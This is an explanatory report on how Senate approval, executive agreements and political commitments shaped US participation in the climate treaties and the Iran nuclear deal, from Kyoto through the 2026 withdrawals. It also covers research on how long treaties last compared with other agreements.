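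Members of the convention report their emissions, meet every year at a Conference of the Parties (COP) and negotiate more detailed agreements. The convention set a goal for industrialised countries to return their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. The United States insisted that this goal not be binding, according to Just Security's *Legal and Practical Implications of the U.S. Withdrawal from the U.N. Framework*, by the former climate negotiator Sue Biniaz and the law professor Jean Galbraith. The Senate approved the convention by voice vote without opposition. The Foreign Relations Committee put on record that any later agreement with binding targets would also have to come to the Senate.

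### The Senate's warning before Kyoto

In 1995 the convention's members, including the United States, agreed to negotiate stronger commitments for industrialised countries but no new ones for developing countries. Many senators objected to that division. On 25 July 1997, less than five months before the Kyoto conference, the Senate adopted a resolution by Robert Byrd and the Nebraska Republican Chuck Hagel. The vote was 95 to 0, with five senators not voting, according to the U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 105th Congress* (1997).

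The Byrd–Hagel resolution set two conditions for an American signature. An agreement that limited industrialised countries' emissions had to include scheduled limits for developing countries in the same period and avoid serious harm to the American economy. The resolution was not binding. It covered any agreement under the convention reached at Kyoto "or thereafter", according to ProPublica's *S.RES.98*. Its sponsors included Jesse Helms and Byron Dorgan, who took opposite sides on the nuclear test ban two years later.

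The unanimous vote makes the Senate look more hostile to a climate treaty than it was. Senators who wanted an agreement could vote for the resolution because it did not rule one out. Later that year, one senator argued in the Congressional Record that Clinton's negotiating position fully met both conditions.

The Kyoto Protocol, concluded on 11 December 1997, did not meet the first condition. It required the United States to cut its emissions to 7 per cent below 1990 levels by 2008–2012 and set no limits for developing countries. Byrd (1998), in *Global Climate Change*, told the Senate that its leaders had created a group to monitor the negotiations, as the resolution recommended, and that six senators from both parties had worked at Kyoto as part of the American delegation. One of them, John Kerry, later negotiated the Paris Agreement as secretary of state.

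The Clinton administration signed the protocol in November 1998, knowing that the Senate would reject it as it stood. It said at the time that it would not submit the protocol to the Senate until important developing countries agreed to participate meaningfully. Other governments therefore knew the Senate's conditions and the president's intention to wait, and nobody at Kyoto had reason to think the Senate was likely to consent.

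Clinton's conduct is harder to defend as bargaining. European governments had accepted emissions trading, which let countries buy part of their reductions abroad, largely because the United States wanted it. In return they got an American target that had no realistic chance of Senate approval. Clinton was gambling that developing countries would later accept limits that the 1995 terms had excluded. The gamble was poor, but he was open about it, so bad faith is an unconvincing explanation.

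Clinton also had little opportunity to show good faith by acting alone, because Congress used spending laws to stop agencies from issuing rules to carry out the protocol before the Senate approved it. In 1998, Helms demanded that Clinton submit Kyoto for a vote it was certain to lose. It would have failed even under a simple-majority rule, because no senator was willing to vote against the Byrd–Hagel conditions.

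George W. Bush had opposed the protocol as a candidate, and in March 2001 he announced that he would not seek its ratification. He cited the 95–0 vote, the exemption of China and India, and the cost to the American economy. The announcement openly changed US policy after an election, but it had little practical effect because Clinton had also lacked the Senate votes for ratification. The protocol took effect in 2005 without the United States.

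### How Paris avoided the Senate

Obama's negotiators designed their proposals for Paris so that he could join without a Senate vote. They even avoided the name "protocol". According to Wirth's *Cracking the American Climate Negotiators' Hidden Code* (2016), governments understood before the 2009 Copenhagen conference that the word would complicate American participation.

In October 2014, more than a year before the Paris conference, the American climate envoy Todd Stern explained that the agreement would legally require each country to submit a plan for its emissions, account for its progress, accept reviews and update the plan periodically, but would not bind the country to the target in its plan. The United States offered to cut its emissions by 26 to 28 per cent from 2005 levels by 2025. The European Union and Norway described their targets as legally binding. In October 2015 the State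 Department assured Bob Corker, who then chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, that it was not seeking binding targets for any country.

On 12 December 2015 the French hosts distributed what they called the final draft. Article 4.4 stated that developed countries "shall" continue to take the lead by adopting economy-wide emission targets, while developing countries "should" continue to strengthen their efforts. In international agreements, "shall" normally creates a legal obligation and "should" does not. *The constitutionally critical, last-minute correction to the Paris climate change accord* (Lederman 2015) recounts that Kerry told the French the United States could not support the agreement unless they changed "shall". The French warned that reopening the text might destroy the deal, because India and others also wanted changes.

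The French foreign minister, Laurent Fabius, solved the problem by including "should" in a list of small technical corrections. Exchange Monitor reports that he approved the list before any country could object. Some developing countries disliked this way of meeting an American request, according to TWN's *Paris Update No. 17* (2015). Press reports attributed the original "shall" to tired staff. Stern doubted that explanation because the word had not appeared in any earlier draft.

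Kerry's delegation apparently believed a binding emissions target would require approval by the Senate or both houses of Congress. According to E&E News' *How the world solved the ‘shall’ crisis*, the delegation also objected to "shall" because it would have restored the strict division between rich and poor countries that the United States had opposed since Kyoto. Wirth thought a president might be able to make binding emissions commitments by executive agreement, without Congress. If he was right, the Constitution left Obama more freedom than the negotiators assumed, and other governments changed the text to suit a political judgement as well as a legal one.

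An American diplomat quoted by Lederman said the United States could legally join the Paris Agreement without Congress because the emissions targets were not binding and the binding parts were consistent with agreements the country had already approved. On this view, Paris mainly filled in details of the 1992 convention. Nevitt and Patel (2026), in *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?*, classify Paris as a sole executive agreement. That label does not fit exactly, because the diplomat's explanation relied partly on the Senate's consent to the convention.

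The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, argued that joining the convention did not authorise a president to commit his successors to increasingly ambitious targets. The Paris Agreement requires each member to submit a new plan every five years and to take domestic measures aimed at achieving it. Those duties are more specific than anything the Senate approved in 1992, but each government still chooses its own target. The administration's case was therefore strong on the targets but easier to dispute on the five-year cycle.

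Wirth warned that the non-binding form might make American commitments less durable. But Obama had no realistic chance of winning 67 votes from a Senate with a Republican majority, so without an executive agreement the United States probably would not have joined.

### In and out of Paris

The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal from the Paris Agreement* (2025) gives the date of each American entry and exit up to 2025, and the United Nations' *Paris Agreement* (2025) confirms when the second exit took effect.

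| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 3 September 2016 | Obama's government deposits its acceptance |
| 4 November 2016 | The agreement takes effect |
| 1 June 2017 | Donald Trump announces that he intends to withdraw |
| 4 November 2019 | The United States gives formal notice |
| 4 November 2020 | The first withdrawal takes effect |
| 20 January 2021 | Joe Biden signs a new acceptance |
| 19 February 2021 | The United States becomes a member again |
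| 20 January 2025 | Trump orders a second withdrawal |
| 27 January 2025 | The United States gives formal notice |
| 27 January 2026 | The second withdrawal takes effect |

The Paris Agreement took effect four days before Trump, who had promised to cancel it, won the 2016 election. Its exit clause delayed withdrawal, because a member must belong for three years before giving notice and then wait another year to leave. Trump gave notice on the first permitted day, and the United States left the day after the 2020 election. It rejoined under Biden 107 days later.

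The three-year minimum had expired by the time Trump returned to office, so the second exit took only a year. Under his order, the United States would treat the withdrawal as effective immediately, but under the agreement it remained a member until January 2026. Other members got little cooperation from it during the notice period. The United States sent no delegation to the annual conference and did not submit its mandatory report on greenhouse gas emissions.

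### Notice to leave the convention

Trump kept the United States in the 1992 convention during his first term, and his officials participated constructively in its meetings. On 7 January 2026 he ordered the government to withdraw from 66 international bodies, including the convention. His memorandum, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), defined withdrawal from UN bodies as ending participation or funding as far as the law allowed. It was therefore unclear whether he would formally withdraw the country from the treaty.

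The United Nations (2026) recorded the American notice of withdrawal from the 1992 climate convention on 27 February 2026. The withdrawal takes effect on 27 February 2027, so the United States is still legally a member in December 2026. No other country has announced that it will leave, according to Carbon Brief's *What Trump’s US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean*.

The United States stayed in the convention far longer than it stayed in Paris. The convention also demands much less, so this difference does not show that Senate approval makes an agreement more durable. A president hostile to climate policy could remain in the convention without having to do much, as Trump did for four years.

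The Constitution does not say whether a president may leave a treaty without the Senate. This was at issue in the Taiwan case of 1979 and is again in the dispute over Trump's withdrawal from the 1992 convention. Most American lawyers think a president may leave a Senate-approved treaty if the treaty permits it and neither the Senate's resolution nor a statute forbids it. Both conditions favour Trump, since he used the convention's exit clause and Congress had passed no law to keep the country in.

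Harold Koh, a former legal adviser to the State Department, argues that presidents have no general power to withdraw from international agreements. He proposes a "mirror image" rule, under which leaving an agreement would require the same kind of approval as joining it. For the convention, that would mean the consent of Congress or two-thirds of the Senate. The rule would not have prevented a president from leaving the Paris Agreement, which Obama joined without either form of consent. No court has adopted the rule, and Nevitt and Patel, who find it compelling, acknowledge that it is untested.

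They also apply the test that Justice Robert Jackson set out in a 1952 case on presidential power. Jackson thought a president was strongest when acting with the approval of Congress and weakest when acting against its will. When Congress had not expressed a view, the president acted in a "zone of twilight" where his authority was uncertain. Opponents of the withdrawal can argue that the 1992 approval expresses the will of the Senate. Trump's lawyers can reply that a vote from 1992 is no evidence of what Congress wants now, and that Congress could have protected the convention as it tried to protect the Open Skies Treaty.

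Schonhardt (2026) explains in *Trump erased the Senate's 1992 vote on a climate treaty* that anyone who sued would first have to show a specific injury from the withdrawal. Koh pointed out that climate change harms everybody, so it is difficult for one person to claim an unusual harm. The convention does not oblige the United States to cut its emissions by any particular amount, so even a state with flood damage would struggle to connect its losses to the exit. Curtis Bradley, whose research on withdrawals the Senate heard in 2017, expected the courts either to decline the case or to side with Trump.

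### Could a later president rejoin on the 1992 vote?

The exit from the convention could make the exit from Paris harder to reverse. Only members of the convention can belong to the Paris Agreement, so a president who wanted to return to Paris would first have to rejoin the convention. If that required another Senate vote, 34 senators could keep the country out of both.

Galbraith (2020), in *Rejoining Treaties*, argues that a president would not need another Senate vote to rejoin a treaty, because the Senate's original consent remains valid after a withdrawal. A president who lacked 67 votes could also try to rejoin by executive agreement, but that would raise separate legal doubts and probably provoke Congress.

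Galbraith begins with the wording of the Senate's resolutions, which seldom prevents a president from using them again to rejoin a treaty. Presidents sometimes ratify a treaty years after the Senate votes, so the resolutions also remain valid for that long. The nearest precedent is UNESCO, the UN's cultural organisation. Ronald Reagan withdrew the United States from it, and George W. Bush rejoined in 2003, apparently relying on the statute that had authorised American membership decades earlier. Galbraith adds that a president's power to leave a treaty unilaterally should not include the power to cancel a decision of the Senate.

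She accepts that a president could not rely on the Senate's old consent to rejoin a treaty if its wording ruled this out, if two-thirds of the Senate had changed it, or if Congress had passed a law against rejoining. The treaty must also allow a former member to return. The convention readily allows this, but a treaty between two countries can be revived only if the other country agrees.

The Competitive Enterprise Institute, which opposes the convention and campaigns against climate regulation, reads the law differently. Its *Trump withdraws from UN Framework Convention; ends illusion we’ll always have Paris* claims that future presidents could rejoin Paris on their own authority only after the Senate had approved the convention again. Michael Gerrard, a climate lawyer at Columbia University, was appalled by the withdrawal but told Inside Climate News, in *As the Trump Administration Withdraws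 From Climate Treaties, Legal Scholars Debate*, that the question of rejoining was unsettled.

Galbraith has the better argument about the text, because nothing in the 1992 resolution limits the Senate's consent to a single period of membership. But no president has rejoined a Senate-approved treaty under the original consent. She made the same case for the Open Skies Treaty, but Biden chose not to rejoin it. The UNESCO precedent is also imperfect, because it involved a statute, which stays in force until Congress repeals it.

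Congress could settle the matter by legislation. The No Climate Treaties Act, introduced in the Senate on 28 January 2026, would require Senate consent to join or rejoin any climate agreement. Congress Docket's *No Climate Treaties Act of 2026* (2026) shows no progress since the bill's referral to the Foreign Relations Committee that day. If existing law clearly required a new vote, as CEI claims, the part of the bill on rejoining would be unnecessary.

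Without such a law, a president who took office in January 2029 could return the United States to both agreements within about four months. Membership of the convention begins 90 days after a government deposits its papers, and membership of Paris begins 30 days after a further deposit. The three-year minimum in each exit clause would presumably start again, so the United States could not formally leave before the spring of 2033. Other governments would gain four years of legal American membership, though the American absence from meetings in 2025 shows that membership can guarantee little.

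Galbraith concedes that her reading would allow presidents to repeatedly leave and rejoin treaties. Nevitt and Patel think that repeated reversals have already damaged American credibility, and they partly blame Congress for letting the president decide both when to join and when to withdraw.

### How other governments responded

No other country has followed the United States out of the Paris Agreement. The closest case is Canada, which announced in 2011 that it would leave the Kyoto Protocol. One reason its government gave was that Kyoto did not cover the two largest emitters, the United States and China, although Canada was also far from meeting its own target.

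Paris pledges did not collapse after the first American exit. By 2022, 74 per cent of the governments that had submitted new or updated plans had strengthened them, according to a UN review cited by the Congressional Research Service. The United States had returned by then, so this is weak evidence of how others would behave during a long absence. In November 2024 the UN found "stagnation" in the combined ambition of national plans. The second exit cannot explain that slowdown, because the United States was still a member and Trump had not yet returned to office.

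Some researchers think the Paris Agreement can survive an American withdrawal because its members do not exchange concessions. Each government sets a target according to its own interests, and no target depends on what another country does. The environmental loss can still be large. A 2024 study used a trade model to estimate that the global reduction in emissions would be 38 per cent smaller if the United States alone broke its pledge than if every country kept its pledge.

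Governments have found it harder to agree since the second exit. The 2025 conference, COP30, ended without a plan to phase out fossil fuels. In *Kicking climate can down the road amid fears of another weak summit*, Dinakar (2025) blamed the American exit for making a weak result worse and noted that Canada had relaxed its oil drilling rules. COP31 in Antalya, Turkey, ended on 22 November 2026 without an overall political agreement. That had not happened since Copenhagen in 2009, according to Hindustan Times' *COP31 failure represents a serious setback for global climate action*.

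The absence of the United States does not fully explain the collapse in Antalya. The European Union, Panama, the Marshall Islands and others rejected the final draft because it was too weak and did not mention fossil fuels (Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026)). War in Iran and high oil prices had also made governments more concerned about energy supplies. But without the United States, the talks lacked a country that had once been able to broker deals. James Fletcher, who led the Caribbean negotiators, said in The Korea Times' *Can climate diplomacy build on collapse of COP31?* (2026) that no party had enough standing to bring opponents together.

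After Antalya, some delegates called for reforming the rule that every decision needs consensus. Others put more hope in smaller groups of willing countries, and about 90 governments are expected at a separate conference on fossil fuels in 2027. These proposals respond to years of deadlock, and none is specifically meant to guard against another American exit.

American politics had a clearer effect on the design of climate agreements before the United States left the Paris Agreement. Industrialised countries accepted binding emissions targets at Kyoto. In the 2015 Paris Agreement, they made targets non-binding for everyone, partly so that an American president could join without Senate approval. The United States has now left the agreement twice, and the remaining members still have no binding targets.

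## The Iran nuclear deal and the commitment made without the Senate

The nuclear deal with Iran had a weaker legal form than the Paris Agreement, which is at least partly binding. Iran, the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) in Vienna on 14 July 2015. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in exchange for relief from sanctions. Barack Obama treated the American part as a political commitment and did not ask for the Senate's consent. Donald Trump withdrew from the deal in May 2018, while UN inspectors were reporting that Iran was complying with it.

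### Nuclear limits for sanctions relief

Most nuclear power stations run on uranium enriched to 3–5 per cent, while a bomb needs about 90 per cent. The same centrifuges can produce both. In July 2015 Secretary of State John Kerry told a U.S. House committee that Iran had 19,000 centrifuges and enough material for 10 to 12 bombs, though it would have had to enrich that material further. Iran was also close to finishing a reactor that could produce plutonium for one or two bombs a year.

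The JCPOA capped enrichment at 3.67 per cent and the stock of enriched uranium at 300 kilograms, both for 15 years. Iran could keep about 6,000 centrifuges for the first ten years and had to redesign the reactor to produce little plutonium. The United States wanted Iran to need at least a year, instead of two or three months, to make enough material for one bomb.

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitored Iran's declared nuclear sites and could ask to visit others. Iran could delay such a visit for up to 24 days. Ernest Moniz, the energy secretary, told the House committee that work with uranium would leave traces that inspectors could still find. He conceded that Iran would have a better chance of hiding work on parts without nuclear material, such as triggers.

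In return, Iran mainly wanted relief from secondary sanctions, which threaten to cut foreign companies off from American markets and banks if they do business with Iran. Congress had written many of these sanctions into law, so Obama could not repeal them. Instead, he waived them for 120 or 180 days at a time. A successor who opposed the deal could restore the sanctions by not renewing the waivers.

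The negotiators also made it easy to bring back UN sanctions, through a procedure diplomats called "snapback". Any participant could complain to the Security Council that another was seriously failing to meet its commitments. The sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that resolution.

### Why Obama did not ask the Senate

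When a Republican congressman asked Kerry why the deal was not a treaty, he answered that "you can't pass a treaty anymore" and mentioned the Senate's rejection of the disability rights convention. Later in the hearing he added that the United States had no diplomatic relations with Iran, that there were several other parties to satisfy, and that a political agreement was the easiest way to achieve the government's goals. Groves (2015) concluded in *What John Kerry Gets Wrong About the Senate* that Obama had avoided the treaty process purely for expedience.

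Obama bypassed the Senate partly for expedience, but the choice had precedent and was not clearly unlawful. His press secretary cited the 2013 arrangement with Russia to remove Syria's chemical weapons, which Congress had not approved either. The statute on arms control agreements did not apply, because it concerns limits on American forces and weapons, not Iranian ones.

Officials also argued that the legal form mattered little. In November 2015 the State Department wrote to Mike Pompeo, then a Republican congressman, that the JCPOA was not a treaty, an executive agreement or even a signed document, according to National Review's *A Trip Down Memory Lane*. The department said the deal's success would depend on inspections and on America's ability to restore sanctions. This was a good answer to Americans who feared that Iran would cheat, but Iran's only protection if the United States stopped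 complying was its ability to start enriching again.

A political commitment also had no effect on the 50 states, many of which had their own sanctions. Kerry confirmed to Ron DeSantis, then a Florida congressman, that the deal would not override those sanctions. The federal government could only urge states to cooperate.

On 20 July 2015 the Security Council unanimously endorsed the deal in Resolution 2231. At American insistence, the deal took effect only 90 days later, so that Congress could review it. UN members must obey the Council's decisions but have more freedom to disregard its recommendations. In the resolution, the Council *decided* to end its earlier sanctions on certain conditions, to restrict trade in arms and missile technology with Iran, and to establish the snapback procedure. It only *called upon* governments to support the JCPOA. On the usual reading, the resolution therefore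 did not oblige the United States to keep its own sanctions suspended. The Russian government disagreed and accused the United States of violating Security Council resolutions (Iran Watch, *Comment by the Information and Press Department*, 2019).

### The senators' letter and Iran's reply

On 9 March 2015, four months before the deal, 47 of the 54 Republican senators published an open letter to Iran's leaders, organised by Tom Cotton, a new senator from Arkansas. They wrote that they would regard any deal without congressional approval as a mere executive agreement, which the next president could revoke "with the stroke of a pen". They added that Obama would leave office in January 2017, while most of them would remain for years.

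Iran's foreign minister, Javad Zarif, replied that a government acts for the whole state and cannot use domestic law to excuse breaking its international obligations. The Iran Primer's *GOP Letter and Responses* quotes him as saying that a president who revoked the deal would commit "a blatant violation of international law". He also pointed out that most American agreements were executive agreements, so the senators were casting doubt on thousands of their country's promises.

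Zarif described the international rule correctly, but it applies only to binding obligations. Two days after the letter appeared, Kerry told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the administration was not negotiating a "legally binding plan", according to PBS. He wanted to rebut the senators' claim that Congress could rewrite the terms, but his answer also undercut Zarif's argument that a later president would be legally bound. The senators were mistaken in calling the deal an executive agreement, which would have been binding.

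Vice President Joe Biden called it false and dangerous to suggest that a president could not deliver on American commitments. The senators' warning proved correct for this deal, though they were not neutral, since many of them wanted the next president to revoke it. Three days after the letter, Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, remarked that American senators had announced the commitment would be void once Obama's government left office, but Iran still accepted the deal.

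### A review that reversed the treaty rule

Bob Corker, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, did not sign Cotton's letter. He wanted a law giving Congress a say, with enough support from both parties to survive a presidential veto. Congress passed the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act in May 2015, and in the Senate only Cotton voted against it.

The act covers any nuclear agreement with Iran, including a political commitment. The president must send an agreement to Congress within five days, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Congress must review Iran agreement, senators say*. Congress then normally has 30 days to review it, though the act allowed 60 in the summer of 2015. During the review, the president cannot waive statutory sanctions. If Congress enacts a resolution of disapproval, he loses the power to waive them. Kerry said the JCPOA would then die.

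Opponents of a resolution of disapproval can filibuster it, prolonging debate in the Senate until 60 senators vote to end it. If the resolution then wins a majority in both houses, the president can veto it, and Congress can override the veto only with two-thirds of each house. The Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act therefore required far less support for the deal than other routes would have.

| Route | Senators who must support the agreement, if all 100 vote |
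|---|---|
| Article II treaty | 67 |
| Congressional-executive agreement | 51, or 60 to overcome a filibuster |
| Nuclear deal under the review act | 41 to sustain a filibuster, or 34 to uphold a veto |

Under the review act, 34 senators, enough to defeat a treaty, could save the Iran deal by upholding a presidential veto. On 10 September 2015 the Senate voted 58 to 42 to end debate on the resolution of disapproval, two votes short of the 60 required. Four Democrats joined all 54 Republicans in voting to end debate. Two further attempts that month also failed, so Obama never had to veto the resolution. On 11 September the House voted 269 to 162 against a resolution approving the deal. The deal therefore took effect even though majorities in both houses opposed it.

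Critics later accused Congress of reversing the Constitution's treaty rule with the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act. But Obama claimed he could waive the sanctions on his own, and without the act he would probably have done so at once. The act delayed the waivers and gave Congress a vote it would not otherwise have had, but it did not provide the kind of approval that might have discouraged a later president from leaving the deal.

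Congress can weaken a political commitment by controlling the money for it, as it did with Bill Clinton's 1994 Agreed Framework with North Korea. North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for two power reactors, 500,000 tons of fuel oil a year and better relations with the United States. Clinton did not submit the agreement to the Senate, and Republicans won control of both houses less than three weeks after his envoy signed it. South Korea and Japan were to pay for most of the reactors, but the fuel oil depended largely on American money. Congress provided that money grudgingly and with conditions, and deliveries often arrived late. The reactors, promised for 2003, were years behind schedule when the agreement collapsed in 2002. American officials had by then accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment, so Congress was not the only cause of the failure.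 Obama's Iran deal needed no comparable spending, so he could carry out the American side alone, and his successor could stop doing so just as easily.

### Trump's withdrawal

Iran began receiving sanctions relief in January 2016, after inspectors confirmed that it had shipped out most of its enriched uranium, removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges and filled the reactor's core with concrete. Trump campaigned that year on a promise to dismantle the deal.

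The review act required the president to tell Congress every 90 days whether Iran was complying and whether continued sanctions relief was proportionate to what Iran had done. Trump certified both points twice, but refused in October 2017, saying that the relief was out of proportion. This gave Congress 60 days to restore sanctions by a simple majority. The Republicans, who controlled both houses and had opposed the deal in 2015, let the deadline pass, evidently because they did not want to take responsibility for ending it.

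Trump announced the American withdrawal on 8 May 2018. He objected that the deal's main limits would expire, that it did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups, and that inspectors had too little access, including to military sites. He also cited documents that Israeli agents had taken from Tehran, which he said proved that Iran had lied about its past work on a bomb.

Trump was right that the limits were temporary and that the deal did not cover missiles. The Israeli documents concerned work done mostly before 2004, which the IAEA had already described in outline in 2015. They gave a reason to distrust Iran's account of its past nuclear work but did not show that Iran was breaking the deal. The day after Trump's announcement, IAEA head Yukiya Amano said Iran was carrying out its nuclear commitments. His inspectors had found only small breaches. For example, Iran had twice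 briefly exceeded the limit on heavy water, a material used in some reactors, by a slight amount.

Pompeo told senators at his confirmation hearing that he had seen no evidence of Iranian non-compliance. He became secretary of state two weeks before the withdrawal. He later said Trump had decided to stop complying with "the political commitments" attached to the JCPOA, according to Iran Watch's *Secretary Michael R. Pompeo at a Press Availability*. The State Department had used the same description in its 2015 letter to him.

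The restored secondary sanctions also prevented other governments from delivering what they had promised. Total, the French oil company, abandoned a large gas project in Iran. Renault, Siemens and the shipping company Maersk stopped or reduced their business there. The European Union made it illegal for European companies to comply with the American sanctions, but most companies had much more to lose in the United States than in Iran. Britain, France and Germany set up a payment channel for trade with Iran in 2019, but it took more than a year to complete its first transaction, a sale of medical goods. All three governments wanted to keep the deal, but they could not make private companies trade with Iran.

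### What Iran did next

Iran kept to the nuclear limits for about a year after the American withdrawal. In July 2019 it exceeded the caps on its uranium stock and on enrichment, and in November it resumed enrichment at its underground site at Fordow. By April 2021 it was enriching to 60 per cent, a level with little civilian use and close to weapons grade.

Biden tried to revive the deal when he became president. Iranian negotiators asked for a guarantee that no later president would abandon it, and American officials answered that Biden could not give one. The talks failed in 2022. Other disputes contributed, including one over unexplained traces of uranium that inspectors had found in Iran.

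Trump opened new talks in 2025. They collapsed in June, when Israel attacked Iran and the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites (KIOS's *U.S.-Iran nuclear talks wrap up with no announcement of a deal* (2026)). In August Britain, France and Germany began the snapback procedure, and the UN sanctions returned in September, although Iran, Russia and China disputed their validity. The United States had tried to use the same procedure in 2020, but most members of the Security Council said it had lost that right when it left the deal.

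The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, two days after another round of talks, and killed Khamenei. The two sides agreed a ceasefire in April and the Islamabad memorandum in June. The memorandum deferred the nuclear questions to 60 days of further talks, but it soon broke down in a dispute over shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the main sea route for Gulf oil. As of 1 December, Qatari mediators were still trying to restart negotiations, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026).

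Hundreds of kilograms of highly enriched uranium remain hidden in Iran, according to Salem's *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge*. In November 2026 a Saudi-owned broadcaster reported that mediators had proposed capping enrichment at 3.67 per cent and releasing $6 billion to $9 billion in frozen Iranian assets. The report relies on anonymous sources, and the Russian state agency Sputnik brought it to a wider audience in *US, Iran Nearing Preliminary Nuclear Deal* (2026). If the report is accurate, the proposed cap is the one Iran accepted in 2015, which would have lasted until 2031.

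The US withdrawal in 2018 removed Iran's main reason to observe the deal's limits. The withdrawal alone does not explain the wars of 2025 and 2026, since Iran chose to enrich uranium to 60 per cent and Israel had opposed the deal from the start.

The review act still applies. When Trump announced the June memorandum, some Republican senators said he did not have to submit it to Congress because it was only a framework for negotiations. Tim Kaine, a Democrat who helped write the act, thought this might be right if the text contained no nuclear terms. According to Jewish Insider's *Some senators say Iran deal can skip Congress* (2026), he also doubted that opponents of a deal could get the 60 Senate votes they would need.

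Senators of both parties agreed that a final nuclear deal would have to come to Congress. In Semafor's *Republicans and Democrats unite*, Bill Cassidy, a Republican who had signed the 2015 letter, said it should be a treaty. James Lankford, another signatory, applied the letter's argument to a president of his own party, warning that without Congress the next president could decide whether to keep the deal. Republicans lost both houses in the November elections, but Trump could still keep a deal if 34 senators supported his veto.

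### Would Senate approval have saved the deal?

A treaty would have given Iran some advantages, though it would not have stopped a president from leaving. It would probably have contained a notice period, and a breach would have been unlawful. Treaty status could also have let the federal government override state sanctions.

Trump also left a Senate-approved agreement with Iran, the 1955 Treaty of Amity, in October 2018. The treaty covered trade and consular relations and allowed either country to take disputes to the International Court of Justice. Iran used it to challenge the restored sanctions. On 3 October the court ordered the United States to remove obstacles to Iranian imports of food, medicine and aircraft safety parts. Pompeo announced the same day that the United States was ending the treaty. Because the treaty was binding, Iran got a court order and a year's notice, but the main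 sanctions stayed in place.

The better argument for the treaty route is political. A deal that won 67 votes in 2015 would have needed at least 21 Republicans, even if every Democrat had supported it. Some of those senators might have defended it in 2018, and withdrawal might have been politically harder for Trump. This is plausible, but in 2019 Trump withdrew from Reagan's INF Treaty, which the Senate had approved almost unanimously. In that case, though, he could point to Russian violations that the Obama administration had also reported, whereas inspectors were reporting that Iran was complying with the nuclear deal when he left it.

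The larger difficulty is that the JCPOA could not have won 67 votes. It had the support of 42 senators, none of them Republican. Dan Coats, one of the seven Republicans who had declined to sign Cotton's letter, said he would reject any agreement whose limits expired. When a House member told Kerry that the deal should have required Iran to dismantle all its centrifuges and recognise Israel, among other things, Kerry replied that there would have been no negotiation on those terms. In Putnam's terms, the deals acceptable to 67 senators and those acceptable to Iran almost certainly did not overlap. Benjamin Cardin, one of the four Democrats who had opposed the deal, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in 2017 that Obama could not have got it ratified "under any scenario".

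Obama therefore had to choose between a political commitment and no deal. The commitment kept Iran within strict nuclear limits from January 2016 until mid-2019, so it had some value for both countries even though it ended early.

If a future agreement with Iran could win 67 votes, the Senate might be able to protect it better than an ordinary treaty by restricting withdrawal. Curtis Bradley told the same 2017 hearing that the Senate could validly limit a president's use of a treaty's withdrawal clause by attaching a condition to its approval. He doubted that senators would want to do this for every treaty, because it would reduce American flexibility. Like the 2023 law on leaving NATO, such a condition might not stop a determined president from withdrawing.

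## How long American agreements last and what breaking them costs

Donald Trump withdrew the United States from both the Iran nuclear deal, which the Senate had never approved, and the INF Treaty, which it had. Two withdrawals by the same president are not enough to establish whether Senate approval usually makes an agreement last longer, so researchers have compared large numbers of agreements, mostly on little-publicized subjects such as taxation or fisheries. Others have measured how foreign governments treat a country after it leaves a treaty.

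### Treaties outlast other agreements

*Giving the Treaty a Purpose* (Julian Nyarko, 2019) compares how long Article II treaties and congressional-executive agreements stay in force. It tracks American agreements from the 1980s to the early 2010s through *Treaties in Force*, the State Department's regular list of agreements binding the country, and counts an agreement as ended when it drops off the list.

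Many agreements were still in force when Nyarko's data ended, so their full lifespans were unknown. He handled this with survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients outlive the study. It estimates the risk that an agreement in force at the start of a year will end during that year. If that risk is *h* and stays constant, the share of agreements left after *t* years is (1 − *h*)ᵗ. Small differences in *h* add up over time. For example, a risk of 1 per cent a year would leave 82 per cent of agreements in force after twenty years, while 2 per cent would leave 67 per cent.

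Nyarko found that treaties were more durable than executive agreements, even after he accounted for differences in subject, foreign partner and the political situation in Washington. He concluded that the two forms are not interchangeable, although many lawyers had assumed they were, and that presidents would lose something useful if they gave up treaties.

This does not prove that Senate approval makes agreements last longer. Presidents may send the Senate the agreements they already expect to last and use other routes for short-term business. Some agreements also end because they have been fully carried out. An agreement to sell surplus grain ends once the grain has arrived, whereas an extradition treaty has no natural end. Controlling for subject removes only part of this problem, because agreements on the same subject can have different purposes.

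Presidents may choose between treaties and agreements approved by Congress out of custom, rather than by how long they expect a commitment to last. In *Treaties' End*, Hathaway (2008) examined two decades of American practice and found no rational basis for which agreements took which form. For example, presidents sent the Law of the Sea Convention to the Senate as a treaty but concluded most other fisheries and maritime agreements through Congress. If so, presidents' expectations explain less of the difference in survival between the two forms.

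If an American president proposes a treaty, the record suggests that the agreement will probably last longer than one in another form, whatever the reason. But a foreign government that insists on a treaty when the president would have preferred another form cannot expect the same benefit, because treaties may last longer because of the kind of agreement that usually becomes one, not because of their legal form.

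How long a treaty stays in force is also an imperfect measure of whether a country keeps its word. New START remained in force for almost three years after Russia suspended its participation, and the United States observed SALT II for years even though the treaty never took effect.

### The harder route as a signal

In *The President and International Commitments* (2005), Lisa Martin explained why a president might seek the Senate's consent to an agreement when an easier procedure is available. Foreign governments cannot see whether a president means to keep a promise. The Senate process takes time and political favours, which a president would be reluctant to spend on an agreement of little value, so seeking consent can show that the commitment is serious.

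The argument depends on how great a burden Senate approval is. Suppose an agreement is worth *V* to a president who intends to keep it and a smaller amount, *v*, to one who does not. If the burden of winning approval is *c*, seeking it distinguishes the two presidents only when *v* < *c* < *V*. Both will seek approval if *c* is less than *v*, and neither will if *c* is greater than *V*.

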